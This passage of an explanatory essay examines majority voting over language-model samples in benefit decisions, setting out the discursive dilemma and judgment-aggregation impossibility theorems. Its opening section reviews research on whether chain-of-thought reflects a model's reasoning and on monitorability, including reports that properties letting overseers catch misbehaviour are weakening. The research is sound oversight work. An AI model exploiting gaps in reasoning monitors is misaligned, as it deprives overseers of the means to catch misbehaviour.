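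Some tests alter the written reasoning, on the assumption that if the steps produce the answer, damaging the steps should change the answer. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took problems that all nine of their open-weight reasoning models could solve, including 600 in maths. They cut each correct chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a passage from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the altered text eight times. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations were right for nearly every problem.

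The reasoning may still have affected the answer. The models often recovered by writing something like "wait" and checking the step, and recovery from noise or errors could more than triple the length of the chain. Rewording a chain without changing its content lowered accuracy, and von Recum and colleagues found that it also suppressed expressions of doubt. Someone looking for the reasons behind a decision would skip over a "let me check", but it may contribute more to the answer than the argument around it.

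Readers also have trouble telling which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one geometry problem, the model made two similar-looking remarks about a possible error. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Language models acting as judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far less well than was possible using the measurements.

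Mehta tested voted samples. For each of 100 grade-school maths problems, Mehta drew 1, 5 and 20 samples from each of four models, then asked the model for the answer with no reasoning. A sample scored 1 if its answer differed from the no-reasoning answer, which Mehta took to mean that the reasoning had made a difference, and 0 if the two matched. GPT-5.2's average score stayed between 0.50 and 0.54. Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.27 with one sample, 0.89 with five and 0.66 with twenty. Mehta suggests that Claude second-guesses itself when it has to produce several attempts. That can't be right if the program draws the samples separately, because no sample has access to the others. A measurement error seems more likely. For instance, if the parser misread an answer, the test could record a difference that the reasoning had not caused.

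The test is also weak evidence about faithfulness. A person who can do a sum in their head may still work it out properly on paper, and reasoning that turns a correct first guess into a wrong answer would get a perfect score.

Single samples from newer models may be less informative. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that let overseers catch a system's misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), researchers at OpenAI say they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Catching misbehaviour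 from a text and fully explaining a decision from it are different tasks, but both depend on the text containing what mattered.

However, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Training can also help. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Their methods made the reasoning mention the hint more often and made the answer depend more on the written steps. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for reasoning that carries information about the model's output, which also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. An agency could reasonably prefer a model trained in these ways, but it would still have to test the model on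 its own kind of case.

The original reasoning text may not be available to test. *Beyond Training* (2026), which lists what the main vendors disclose, reports that OpenAI provides summaries, that Anthropic offers a mode in which a model summarises the reasoning, and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default.

### A label for the text

A single sample's reasoning can still be useful to the claimant. A valid proof establishes a theorem however its author found it. Similarly, if the claimant's income really is over the limit, sample 4's argument establishes that they don't qualify. The claimant can check their income against payslips, but the vote count gives them no such way to check the answer. Whether the sample's reasoning justifies the answer depends on whether it is correct, and the three arguments above don't address that.

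The trouble begins when the agency presents the text as the reason why the system answered No. On a panel of judges, one judge can write for several because the others read the draft and decide whether to join it, and a judge who reaches the same result on other grounds can write separately. Samples 5 to 9 had no access to sample 4's text and could not join it. The agency therefore has to find out for itself how far they agree and tell the claimant. In the benefits case, an honest label might read:

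> The system drew nine samples from one model. Six answered No and three answered Yes, so it returned No. The reasoning below is from sample 4, the earliest of the six. Two other No samples gave the same reason. The other three No samples accepted your income but found that you are not resident. Sample 4's reasoning is one argument for the decision and did not decide it alone. We have not tested whether this reasoning reflects what led the model to answer No in that sample.

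The sentence about the other three samples is the most useful to the claimant, who now knows to send a lease as well as payslips. It is also the hardest to produce, because a person or program has to read every winning sample and sort the grounds. If the agency sends a summary instead, the label should state that a model wrote it after the vote and list the samples that model read. If the vendor supplies only summaries of the reasoning, the label should state that too.

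The agency could partly fill the gap described in the last sentence of the label. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) offers a possible model, dividing monitoring into five conditions that must all hold and proposing an indicator for each, so that the earliest failure shows where monitoring broke down. A label could likewise report separately whether the text is the sample's original reasoning, whether that reasoning led to the sample's answer, and how many other winning samples gave the same reason for the answer.

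*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a way to test whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning. The researcher changes a factor cited as decisive in the reasoning, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. The agency could lower the income in a copy of the file until it is clearly under the limit, and draw new samples. Samples that still conclude the claimant is resident should now end in Yes. If many of them end in No, something other than income is probably driving the refusals, and the agency should not give income as the reason.

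## How can most samples accept the reasons for one answer and vote for another?

In the benefits case, six of nine samples answered No, even though most samples accepted each premise for Yes. Samples 1 to 6 found the claimant resident, and samples 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 found the income below the limit.

| Proposition | Samples accepting | Samples rejecting | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant is resident ($a$) | 6 | 3 | Yes |
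| The income is below the limit ($b$) | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| A claimant qualifies if and only if both hold | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| The claimant qualifies ($c$) | 3 | 6 | No |

If the agency reported every majority, it would tell the claimant that most samples found them resident, most found their income low enough, and most refused the claim. All three statements would be true, but the first two are reasons to pay the benefit.

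No sample made a logical error. The conflict arises because different samples make up the two majorities, and only samples 1, 2 and 3 belong to both. A sample votes Yes only if it accepts both premises, so there are three Yes votes. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, gives the exact condition. If $n_a$ of the $n$ voters accept the first premise, $n_b$ accept the second and $n_{ab}$ accept both, the majorities conflict when

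$$n_a > \frac n2, \qquad n_b > \frac n2, \qquad n_{ab} < \frac n2$$

With nine samples, that means at least five for each premise and at most four for both.

### From a contract case to a general problem

According to *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* (Liu and Xia, 2022), Poisson described a similar paradox in 1837, and so did the Italian author Vacca in 1921. *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (Mongin, 2012) traces the modern discussion to two works by American legal theorists, a 1992 article by Lewis Kornhauser and *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993). The 1993 work made the paradox a central topic and supplied the standard example.

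Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, retell that example. Three judges hear a contract case. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both. Another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds a valid contract but no breach. If the court votes on the case as a whole, the defendant wins 2 to 1. If it votes on each issue and applies the law to the results, the plaintiff wins, because the judges find a valid contract by 2 to 1 and a breach by 2 to 1. Kornhauser and Sager called this disagreement between the two methods the doctrinal paradox.

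The example is deliberately simple. Mongin notes that real contract law is more complex, and the real cases that Kornhauser and Sager examined were too intricate to show the paradox so clearly. Mongin also suggests a variant in which the three judges sit separately and a fourth judge later has to rule based on their decisions. The fourth judge must choose whether to use only their verdicts or also their findings on the issues. An official who reads nine finished samples is in much the same position.

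Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem is not specific to courts. In Pettit's example, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to give it up only if the danger is serious and the safety measure would work. A majority can accept each point, and yet a majority can still vote to keep the pay rise. Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma. It is "discursive" because it can arise wherever a group decides on the basis of reasons, and a "dilemma" because the group must either contradict the premises it accepts or adopt a decision that most members reject.

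Pettit also describes a version for rules in which any one of several grounds is enough. The benefits case has this form when the question is whether to refuse the claim, since a claimant can be refused for being non-resident *or* for earning too much. Six of the nine samples refuse the claim, but neither ground has a majority, because six samples reject the first and six reject the second.

Christian List and Pettit later restated the problem so that the group also votes on the rule. The accepted propositions in the benefits case are then $a$, $b$, $c \leftrightarrow (a \wedge b)$ and not-$c$, which cannot all be true together. This contradiction no longer depends on which propositions are called premises. List and Pettit then proved that no voting rule meeting a few modest conditions avoids such contradictions in every case.

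A group's decision doesn't always have to match its reasons. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia thinks the bistro has the better food and votes for it. Jane thinks the rib restaurant has the better food but votes for the bistro because it is closer. Lisa votes for the rib restaurant because of its food. Most of the friends choose by quality, and most think the rib restaurant is better, but the bistro wins the vote. Kornhauser and Sager think the friends should still go to the bistro, because they are combining preferences and each is the authority on what she prefers. A judgment, by contrast, has to meet an external standard, and a benefits decision is a judgment in this sense. The samples have no preferences about the claimant for the agency to respect. By law, the decision depends on whether the claimant is resident and earns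 too much, so a refusal that neither finding supports needs some other defence.

### A unanimous answer that no majority can explain

In the benefits case, the three Yes samples help create both majorities, so the agency might try counting the premises only among the six samples that voted No. The contradiction disappears, but those six split evenly on each premise, so there is still no majority ground for the refusal.

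A third premise can eliminate even this modest improvement. Suppose the claimant must also have applied before a deadline, and nine samples divide as shown below. List gives the same pattern for three people.

| Samples | Resident? | Income below the limit? | Applied in time? | Answer: qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | no | yes | yes | No |
| 4, 5, 6 | yes | no | yes | No |
| 7, 8, 9 | yes | yes | no | No |
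| Majority | yes, 6–3 | yes, 6–3 | yes, 6–3 | No, 9–0 |

All nine samples answer No, so there are no dissenting samples to set aside. Yet they accept each condition for a Yes by a vote of 6 to 3. Whichever sample the agency sends to the claimant, six of the other eight disagree with its reason for refusing the claim.

Even a 9 to 0 vote doesn't show that the samples shared a reason, though a reader would probably assume they did.

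A unanimous No despite majority support for every premise requires at least three premises. With two, a sample that votes No accepts at most one, so nine No votes include at most nine acceptances, and majorities for both premises require at least ten. A single Yes vote makes both majorities possible. If one sample accepts both premises, four accept only the residence premise and four accept only the income premise, each premise passes 5 to 4 and the answer is No by 8 to 1. With ten premises and ten equal groups of samples, each rejecting only one premise, a different one for each group, every premise has 90% support and the No is still unanimous.

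### How often should this happen?

The conflict in these examples would matter little if it almost never occurred, so List built a simple probability model to find out how often it does. With two premises, a voter can accept both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four probabilities are the same for every voter, and one voter's views are independent of another's.

Both assumptions are simplifications for a court, since judges differ and talk to each other. They fit repeated sampling from one model much better, because samples for a fixed prompt share one set of probabilities and are close to independent. Applying List's results to samples is still an inference, and it requires each sample to contain a consistent view on every premise.

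Suppose the model behind the benefits case is equally likely to produce each of the three patterns in the original nine samples: accept both premises, reject only the income, or reject only residence. The majorities conflict unless one pattern accounts for at least five of the nine samples. The probability of a conflict is therefore

$$1 - 3\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\left(\tfrac13\right)^{j}\left(\tfrac23\right)^{9-j} \approx 0.57$$

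So 57% of reruns would produce a No that contradicts the majority findings. The rest would divide equally among a Yes, a No on income and a No on residence, each with majority findings that match the answer.

List's calculations show that the conflict does not come from using so few samples. The table gives the probability of a conflict for four sets of probabilities. Each set lists, in order, the probabilities that a sample accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, and neither.

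| Probabilities of the four views | 3 voters | 11 voters | 31 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 22% | 62% | 91% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 0.49, 0.20, 0.20, 0.11 | 12% | 36% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.51, 0.20, 0.20, 0.09 | 12% | 34% | 44% | 42% | 26% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The top row is almost the benefits case. There, more sampling turns a likely conflict into a practically certain one. List proved the general result. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a conflict approaches 1 if

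$$\Pr(a) > \tfrac12, \qquad \Pr(b) > \tfrac12, \qquad \Pr(a \wedge b) < \tfrac12$$

By the law of large numbers, each vote share settles near the underlying probability as the number of samples grows. If the model is more likely than not to accept each premise, but less likely than not to accept both in the same sample, a large enough vote will reproduce that pattern. If any of these probabilities is strictly on the other side of one half, the chance of seeing the pattern approaches 0.

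As when only the final answers mattered, taking more samples makes the answer depend less on chance, but here it does the same for the contradiction. An agency that raised its sample size from nine to a thousand would get a very stable No, together with very stable majorities for the two findings that imply a Yes.

In the middle rows, the chance that a voter accepts both premises falls just either side of half, at 49% and 51%. With eleven voters, both rows produce a conflict about a third of the time, and their conflict rates differ clearly only with hundreds of voters. An agency with nine samples therefore could not tell whether a conflict reflects the model's underlying tendencies or chance.

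### The more premises, the wider the range

The range of probabilities that leads to a conflict is easiest to see when a sample's finding on one premise is independent of its findings on the others. If a sample accepts each of two premises with probability $p$, it accepts both with probability $p^2$. A conflict becomes certain in the long run when $p$ is above 0.5 and $p^2$ is below 0.5, which puts $p$ between 0.5 and about 0.707. For $k$ premises, the range is

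$$\tfrac12 < p < \left(\tfrac12\right)^{1/k}$$

| Number of premises | Values of $p$ that lead to a conflict |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 to 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.500 to 0.794 |
| 5 | 0.500 to 0.871 |
| 10 | 0.500 to 0.933 |

If a rule has ten conditions and a model finds each one satisfied 90% of the time, the probability that one sample finds all ten satisfied is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the model usually answers No. With as few as nine samples, there is about an 82% chance that No wins the vote while a majority of samples finds each condition satisfied. Eligibility rules with ten conditions are not unusual, and a 90% rate on each one looks at first like strong support for the claimant.

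List also worked out when such a conflict should occur among voters who tend to be right. Suppose each voter judges each premise correctly with a probability between 0.5 and 0.707, independently of the other premise. If both premises are true, a conflict becomes certain as the group grows. If either is false, the majority eventually rejects it and the conflict disappears. For a model of this kind, a conflict that persisted over thousands of samples would suggest that the claimant qualifies and the No is wrong. But the agency can't assume its model is of this kind, because a model can judge a premise wrongly more often than not on a particular file. This result alone also doesn't settle whether the agency should follow the premises or the answer.

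### When findings depend on each other

It is fair to assume that samples are independent of each other, but much harder to defend assuming that the premises within one sample are. List warns that strong dependence between premises drastically lowers the chance of a conflict. In the extreme case, each voter is right about one premise exactly when right about the other, so voters accept both premises or neither, and the majorities can't conflict.

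Dependence between premises can raise or lower the chance that a sample accepts both. If a model accepts each of two premises two thirds of the time, that chance is 44% when the premises are independent. It rises to 67% if the same samples always accept both, and falls to 33% if no sample ever rejects both. The benefits case is at the low end, which makes it an unfavourable example. But independence would also have produced a conflict over many samples, because 44% is below half.

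A language model writes each finding from text that includes its earlier findings, but it is not obvious which kind of dependence this produces. A sample that first treats the claimant's account of the year abroad as unreliable may then treat the payslips as unreliable too, which would make a conflict less likely. But one failed condition is enough to settle the answer, so a sample that has already found one may accept the remaining conditions with little scrutiny, which would make a conflict more likely.

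If fewer than $1/(2k)$ of the samples reject each of $k$ premises, then fewer than half reject at least one premise, so Yes wins and agrees with the premises. This holds however the rejections of different premises are related. The condition requires more than 75% support for each premise when there are two, and more than 95% when there are ten.

Liu and Xia extended the analysis to any number of premises, any logical rule linking them to the conclusion, and other vote thresholds besides a simple majority. They also let an adversary choose a different probability distribution for each voter from a given set, with only the remaining randomness independent. As the number of voters $n$ grows, the largest and smallest probabilities of a conflict that the adversary can bring about each fall into one of four classes:

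- zero, because no possible combination of votes produces a conflict;
- exponentially small in $n$;
- proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which can happen when the conclusion depends on a single premise and ties matter;
- bounded away from zero, however many voters there are.

Liu and Xia's theorem assumes that every possible view has some minimum probability. With one model and one prompt, the adversary has only one distribution to choose from. The theorem then settles the borderline cases that List left open. One is the bottom row of List's table, where all four views are equally likely. List's calculations appeared to approach 25%, and Liu and Xia prove that the probability of a conflict does not vanish. The more general version would suit a vote that mixes several models or several wordings of a prompt. In one of their examples, every available distribution gives at least a 64% chance of accepting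 both premises, and the risk of a conflict shrinks exponentially as the group grows. In another, the adversary chooses between equal probabilities for all four views and a distribution close to that of the benefits case, and the risk remains however large the group is.

List cites a study of a 1990 California referendum in which voters passed two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third. Fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had voted for that combination. This would have been a discursive dilemma if the state had asked voters to approve the combination as a package and most had rejected it, but nobody voted on a conclusion that depended on all three propositions.

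### A related conflict inside the model

List's model assumes that each voter is consistent. But a language model may contain such conflicts before anyone draws a second sample, because its training text comes from many people who disagree. Betz and Richardson (2022) tested this idea with small models and invented authors in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*.

Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, which the researchers suggest picturing as tennis players ordered by height. The authors wrote short texts in an artificial language that could express only that one player was taller or shorter than another. Each society produced 101,000 texts, which the researchers used to train a new model built on the T5 design. To test what a model had learned, they hid the word for "taller"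 or "shorter" in a sentence and recorded the probability the model gave each.

Majority views can contradict each other even when each author is consistent. Suppose one author ranks three players 1, 2, 3 from tallest to shortest, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and another 3, 1, 2. The authors then hold, by two to one in each case, that player 1 is taller than player 2, that player 2 is taller than player 3, and that player 3 is taller than player 1. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and a model that learned each comparison in proportion to its support would learn all three.

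When most authors had a view on a comparison and could express it, the trained model's probability was close to the share of authors who agreed with it. Some models broke up to one in five of the tested constraints on consistent rankings. Models tended to break more constraints when their authors' majority views did, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson have no other explanation for this pattern, so they conclude that the models' inconsistencies came from the way the models combined the authors' judgments. The correlation is substantial but leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

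Betz and Richardson also reduced the inconsistencies by training the models further on text the models had generated. In one group, violations fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement. The generated texts stated consequences of what a model had learned, including some that it had previously given a low probability.

Betz and Richardson acknowledge that it is an open question how far this carries over to models trained on ordinary language. Their language had no complex sentences, their societies had no true ranking to discover, and their models were tiny by current standards. Their models also combined other people's judgments during training, whereas self-consistency combines a finished model's own answers. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can absorb contradictory majorities from consistent sources, but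 it doesn't show how often a vote over samples will produce them.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how often the discursive dilemma occurs in sampled reasoning. The probability results show which patterns of findings lead to it, but not how common those patterns are when a model reads real files. Data on human groups are also scarce. Liu and Xia attribute this to such decisions often arising in private, infrequent and high-stakes settings, such as courts.

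An agency could easily collect the data from a language model by drawing perhaps a hundred samples on each of a few hundred old files and recording every sample's answer and its finding on each condition. But a sample may stop as soon as one condition fails. If samples 4 to 9 in the benefits case had each mentioned only the condition they rejected, the recorded findings would be split 3 to 3 on both residence and income, and the conflict would not show up in the data.

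The agency could instruct the model to give a finding on every condition even after one has failed. This new prompt would have its own answer distribution, so the conflict might arise more or less often under it than in the agency's past decisions. It would make sense to use the new prompt for live cases too. The files to check first are those where the rule has many conditions and a clear majority of samples, but not nearly all, accept each one.

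## Is there a voting rule that always yields an answer with matching reasons?

In the benefits case, majority voting on every question produced a refusal along with two findings that imply payment. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that no change of threshold prevents such contradictions in every case, whether an agency requires seven votes out of nine to report a finding or accepts only four.

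### The conditions

A voting rule, in this sense, is any procedure that takes each sample's judgments on $a$, $b$ and $c$ and returns one set of judgments for the system. List and Pettit wrote about groups of people, so applying their theorem to samples is an inference. They ask four things of a rule:

1. It works for any samples, as long as each sample judges every proposition and its judgments are consistent.
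2. Its output is complete and consistent. For every proposition, the system accepts either the proposition or its negation but not both, and it accepts whatever follows from its other judgments.
3. It treats the samples equally, so shuffling them changes nothing.
4. It treats the propositions alike. Whether a proposition passes depends only on which samples accept that proposition, and the same test applies to every proposition and every negation.

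The first condition suits sampling well because a model can produce unusual combinations of findings at a temperature above zero, and a rule that fails on some of them offers no guarantee. Equal treatment is natural too, since the samples are numbered only by the order in which they were drawn.

List and Pettit call the last condition systematicity and acknowledge that it is the most demanding. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) splits it into two parts. Independence means that the verdict on residence depends only on the votes about residence. Neutrality means that the same test applies to residence, income and the final answer.

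Independence matters more for an explanation. A claimant who reads "the system found you resident" will assume that the finding is based on the samples' conclusions about residence. That would be a misreading if the finding could change because some samples had reached a different conclusion about the payslips.

### Nine samples that defeat every such rule

Suppose the nine samples divide like this:

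| Number of samples | Accept $a$? | Accept $b$? | Accept $c$? | Accept not-$c$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| Supporters | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The rule treats all samples equally and all propositions alike, so whether it accepts a proposition can depend only on how many samples support it. Five samples support each of the propositions $a$, $b$ and not-$c$, so the rule must accept all three or none.

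If it accepts all three, it accepts that the claimant is resident, that the income is low enough and that the claimant doesn't qualify. This is a contradiction, because $a$ and $b$ together imply $c$.

If it accepts none of them, it has turned down not-$c$, so completeness forces it to accept $c$. But $c$ implies $a$, which the rule has also turned down. This is also a contradiction, so no rule can meet all four conditions.

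The proof does not depend on the threshold. A majority rule accepts all three propositions, which cannot all be true. A rule that requires seven votes accepts none of them, nor does it accept $c$, so it returns no answer. A rule that accepts whatever a minority supports would accept $c$ on its four votes and reject both of the conditions for $c$.

The original nine samples from the benefits case would also have worked, because $a$, $b$ and not-$c$ each have six supporters. But List and Pettit's pattern extends to any odd number of voters from three up. With an even number, a simpler case is enough, because $c$ and not-$c$ can each get half the votes, and the rule must then accept both or neither.

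The theorem assumes complete, consistent samples, but some real samples skip a premise or contradict themselves. The theorem still rules out the same voting rules, because a rule that handles these samples must also handle the complete, consistent ones.

The theorem resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's more famous theorem about combining people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. List and Pettit (2004) compared the two in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* and found that neither follows straightforwardly from the other.

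### Do weaker conditions help?

An impossibility proof is less interesting if its conditions are too strict, and systematicity in particular seems strict. Later researchers therefore weakened the conditions one at a time to see which rules became possible.

Dropping equal treatment allows a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides. For example, the program could draw nine samples and always return the findings of the first. The output is always consistent, but the agency has paid for nine samples and used only one. List reports that Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees proved that if the other conditions stay in place, this change allows only dictatorships.

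Giving up neutrality is more promising. The agency might require six votes for residence, eight for income and three for the final answer. In *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, Nehring and Puppe (2007) studied rules of this kind, requiring that the votes on the premises always agree with the vote on the conclusion. They kept independence and added two mild conditions: extra support never makes a proposition fail, and every consistent set of judgments is a possible result.

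For a rule of the form "$a$ and $b$", they proved that only one family of voting rules meets the requirements. The designer picks a group of voters, and each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ passes if everyone in that group accepts it and is rejected otherwise. If all nine samples are to count equally, the group has to include all nine, so a condition fails if even one sample rejects it.

In the benefits case, this rule rejects $a$, $b$ and $c$. The system would tell the claimant that they don't qualify because they are not resident and earn too much. These reasons imply the answer, but the rule achieves this match by ignoring most of the votes. Six of the nine samples disagreed with each reason, and no sample held both, so the claimant would get the same reasons as in the official's invented letter.

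Even this solution depends on the wording of the law. Suppose a claimant qualifies if they are resident and either have a low income or are disabled. By Nehring and Puppe's theorem, the only rules left are then dictatorships. The same happens with points systems. In their example, a department hires a candidate whose scores for research and teaching add up to at least 10. Some members give the candidate 4 for research and 6 for teaching, and the others give 6 and 4. Everyone agrees that the total is 10, but a rule that credits only the points on which all members agree gives the candidate 4 and 4, for a total of 8.

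*The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) weakens the requirements further. It requires independence only for the premises, and for the conclusion it requires only that the rule never overturn a unanimous vote.

With two conditions, the program can easily satisfy this by taking a majority vote on $a$ and on $b$ and deriving $c$ from the results. If all nine samples answer No, $a$ and $b$ can't both have majorities, so the derived answer is also No.

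With three conditions, this method can fail. In the earlier case with an application deadline, each condition had six supporters although all nine samples answered No, so deriving the answer from the conditions would produce a Yes that no sample gave. Dietrich and Mongin proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three such conditions, if a rule applies the same test to all of them and their negations, always returns complete and consistent judgments, and never overturns a unanimous vote, it must copy its judgments on the conditions from one fixed voter.

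The number three matters because their theorem requires a contradiction that involves at least three premises and disappears if any one proposition is removed. The three conditions and a No answer together form such a contradiction. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-condition benefits rule because that rule doesn't contain one.

### Numerical answers

On maths problems, samples return numbers rather than a yes or no. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the impossibility result to questions with many possible values. It mentions combining the inputs of several AI agents as one application, but does not discuss repeated samples from one model.

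In their main example, three experts estimate a country's productivity, employment and gross domestic product (GDP) for a future year. All three agree that GDP is output per worker multiplied by the number of workers, and each expert's figures fit this equation.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
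| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The median output per worker multiplied by the median number of workers is 2,756 billion, but the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages don't match either, since 103,000 times 30 million is 3,090 billion. A report that justified the median GDP with the other two medians would contain an arithmetic error that none of the experts made.

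The most common value, which self-consistency uses, has the same weakness. Suppose nine samples work out what a farmer earns from selling boxes of eggs:

| Samples | Boxes | Price per box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | $4 | $24 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 8 | $3 | $24 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 6 | $3 | $18 |
| Most common | 6 | $3 | $24 |

The system returns $24, but the most common steps give $18, because six samples counted 6 boxes and six read the price as $3. In this invented case, either two different mistakes happen to lead to the same total, or the three samples that answered $18 made both of the other groups' mistakes. The table alone doesn't show which.

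Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 shows that when three or more variables constrain each other jointly, as in $z = x \times y$, no voting rule satisfies all six of the following conditions. As before, the rule must handle any consistent inputs, return a consistent output and treat voters equally. It must also decide each variable only from the votes on that variable. If the voters split between two complete sets of estimates, the rule must not favour either set for its content. And if one voter switches to the group's result, the result must stay the same.

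Every familiar rule breaks at least one of these conditions. Taking the median or the most common value of each variable can give an inconsistent output. So can averaging, which also fails the last condition. If half the voters say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises if one voter switches from 10 to 15.

Dietrich and List consider independence and the condition about switching voters the most open to challenge. For instance, it isn't obvious why a group should ignore its members' views on productivity and employment when it decides on a GDP figure. Several of the ways around the problem start from this doubt.

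### Leaving the reasons undecided

A system can avoid contradicting itself by taking no position on some questions. Plain self-consistency already does this, since it returns no findings about residence or income that the answer could contradict. But the claimant then gets no reasons, so the answer is left unexplained.

A high threshold is a compromise. List gives the level that guarantees consistency. If $k$ is the size of the largest set of propositions that contradict each other only when taken all together, each proposition needs support from more than

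$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the voters. In the benefits case, the largest such set is $a$, $b$ and not-$c$, so $k=3$ and a finding needs more than two thirds of the votes, which means at least seven out of nine. If three propositions each have seven supporters, at most two samples are missing from each group of supporters and at most six are missing overall. At least three samples must then accept all three propositions. Since every sample is consistent, the three propositions must be consistent as well.

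None of the majorities in the original nine samples reaches seven, so the system decides nothing. A rule with ten conditions has $k=11$, so each finding needs more than 91% of the votes, which means all nine samples. In the earlier example, where the model finds each of the ten conditions satisfied 90% of the time, all nine samples would agree on the final answer in only about 2% of runs.

An agency could keep the ordinary majority for the answer and apply the high threshold only to the reasons. With two conditions and nine samples, this never produces a contradiction. If seven samples accept $a$ and seven accept $b$, at least five accept both, so Yes wins. If seven reject either condition, No wins. This policy seems sensible, but a claimant like the one in the benefits case would still get a refusal without a reason, and claimants most need to know what to contest when the samples are split.

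### Relying on orderly samples

The theorem requires a rule to work for every possible set of samples. Some sets cause no problems, and *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) describes a large class of them. A group is unidimensionally aligned if its members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. For example, the members might be ordered from left to right politically, with each proposition dividing the line at a different point.

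Nine samples might line up from the strictest to the most lenient reading of the file:

| Position in line | Resident? | Income below the limit? | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no | no | No |
| 3–5 | yes | no | No |
| 6–9 | yes | yes | Yes |
| Majority | yes, 7–2 | no, 5–4 | No, 5–4 |

The sample in fifth place has four on either side. The majority on every proposition includes this middle sample, so the majority judgments are the same as its own. They are consistent because that sample is consistent. List also proved that, for aligned groups, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies the remaining conditions (with an allowance for ties when the number of voters is even).

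This is about the best explanation that voting can produce. The agency can send the claimant the middle sample's reasoning, knowing that each of its findings appears in a majority of samples. The agency had no such assurance about sample 4 in the original benefits case.

Those original samples cannot line up, because three groups would each need a separate end of the line, and a line has only two. The three samples that reject residence need one end, and the three that reject the income need another. The three that accept both conditions also need an end, because they are the only ones to answer Yes. In general, with this two-condition rule, alignment fails exactly when the samples include all three of these views.

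Alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. If seven samples accept both conditions, one accepts only residence and one accepts only income, the samples aren't aligned, but the majorities are all for Yes, by 8–1 on each condition and 7–2 on the conclusion. An agency can therefore count the votes on each proposition and check whether the majorities are consistent, without looking for a line.

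The drawback is that the agency cannot choose the findings in its samples. List and Pettit suggest that people may converge through discussion, but there is no discussion between samples drawn separately. Lowering the temperature would make the samples more alike. Near zero they would be identical, and therefore aligned, but nine identical samples would add nothing to a single run.

Dietrich and List show a similar result for numerical estimates. Medians are consistent if, for any two voters, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. One voter then has the median estimate on every variable. The GDP panel doesn't meet this condition, since Expert 3 has the median estimates for productivity and employment but the lowest for GDP.

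Dietrich and List also show that contradictions disappear as the group grows if the voters are independent, equally reliable and accurate enough. For every variable, each voter must be more likely than not to avoid overestimating the true value, and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. The medians then approach the true values, which are consistent with each other. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic for people.

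A single model's samples come closer to meeting the conditions of independence and equal reliability, but the accuracy condition applies to the final answer as well as the premises. In the ten-condition example, if the claimant qualifies, the model is accurate enough on every premise but still usually gets the final answer wrong.

### Letting one verdict depend on the others

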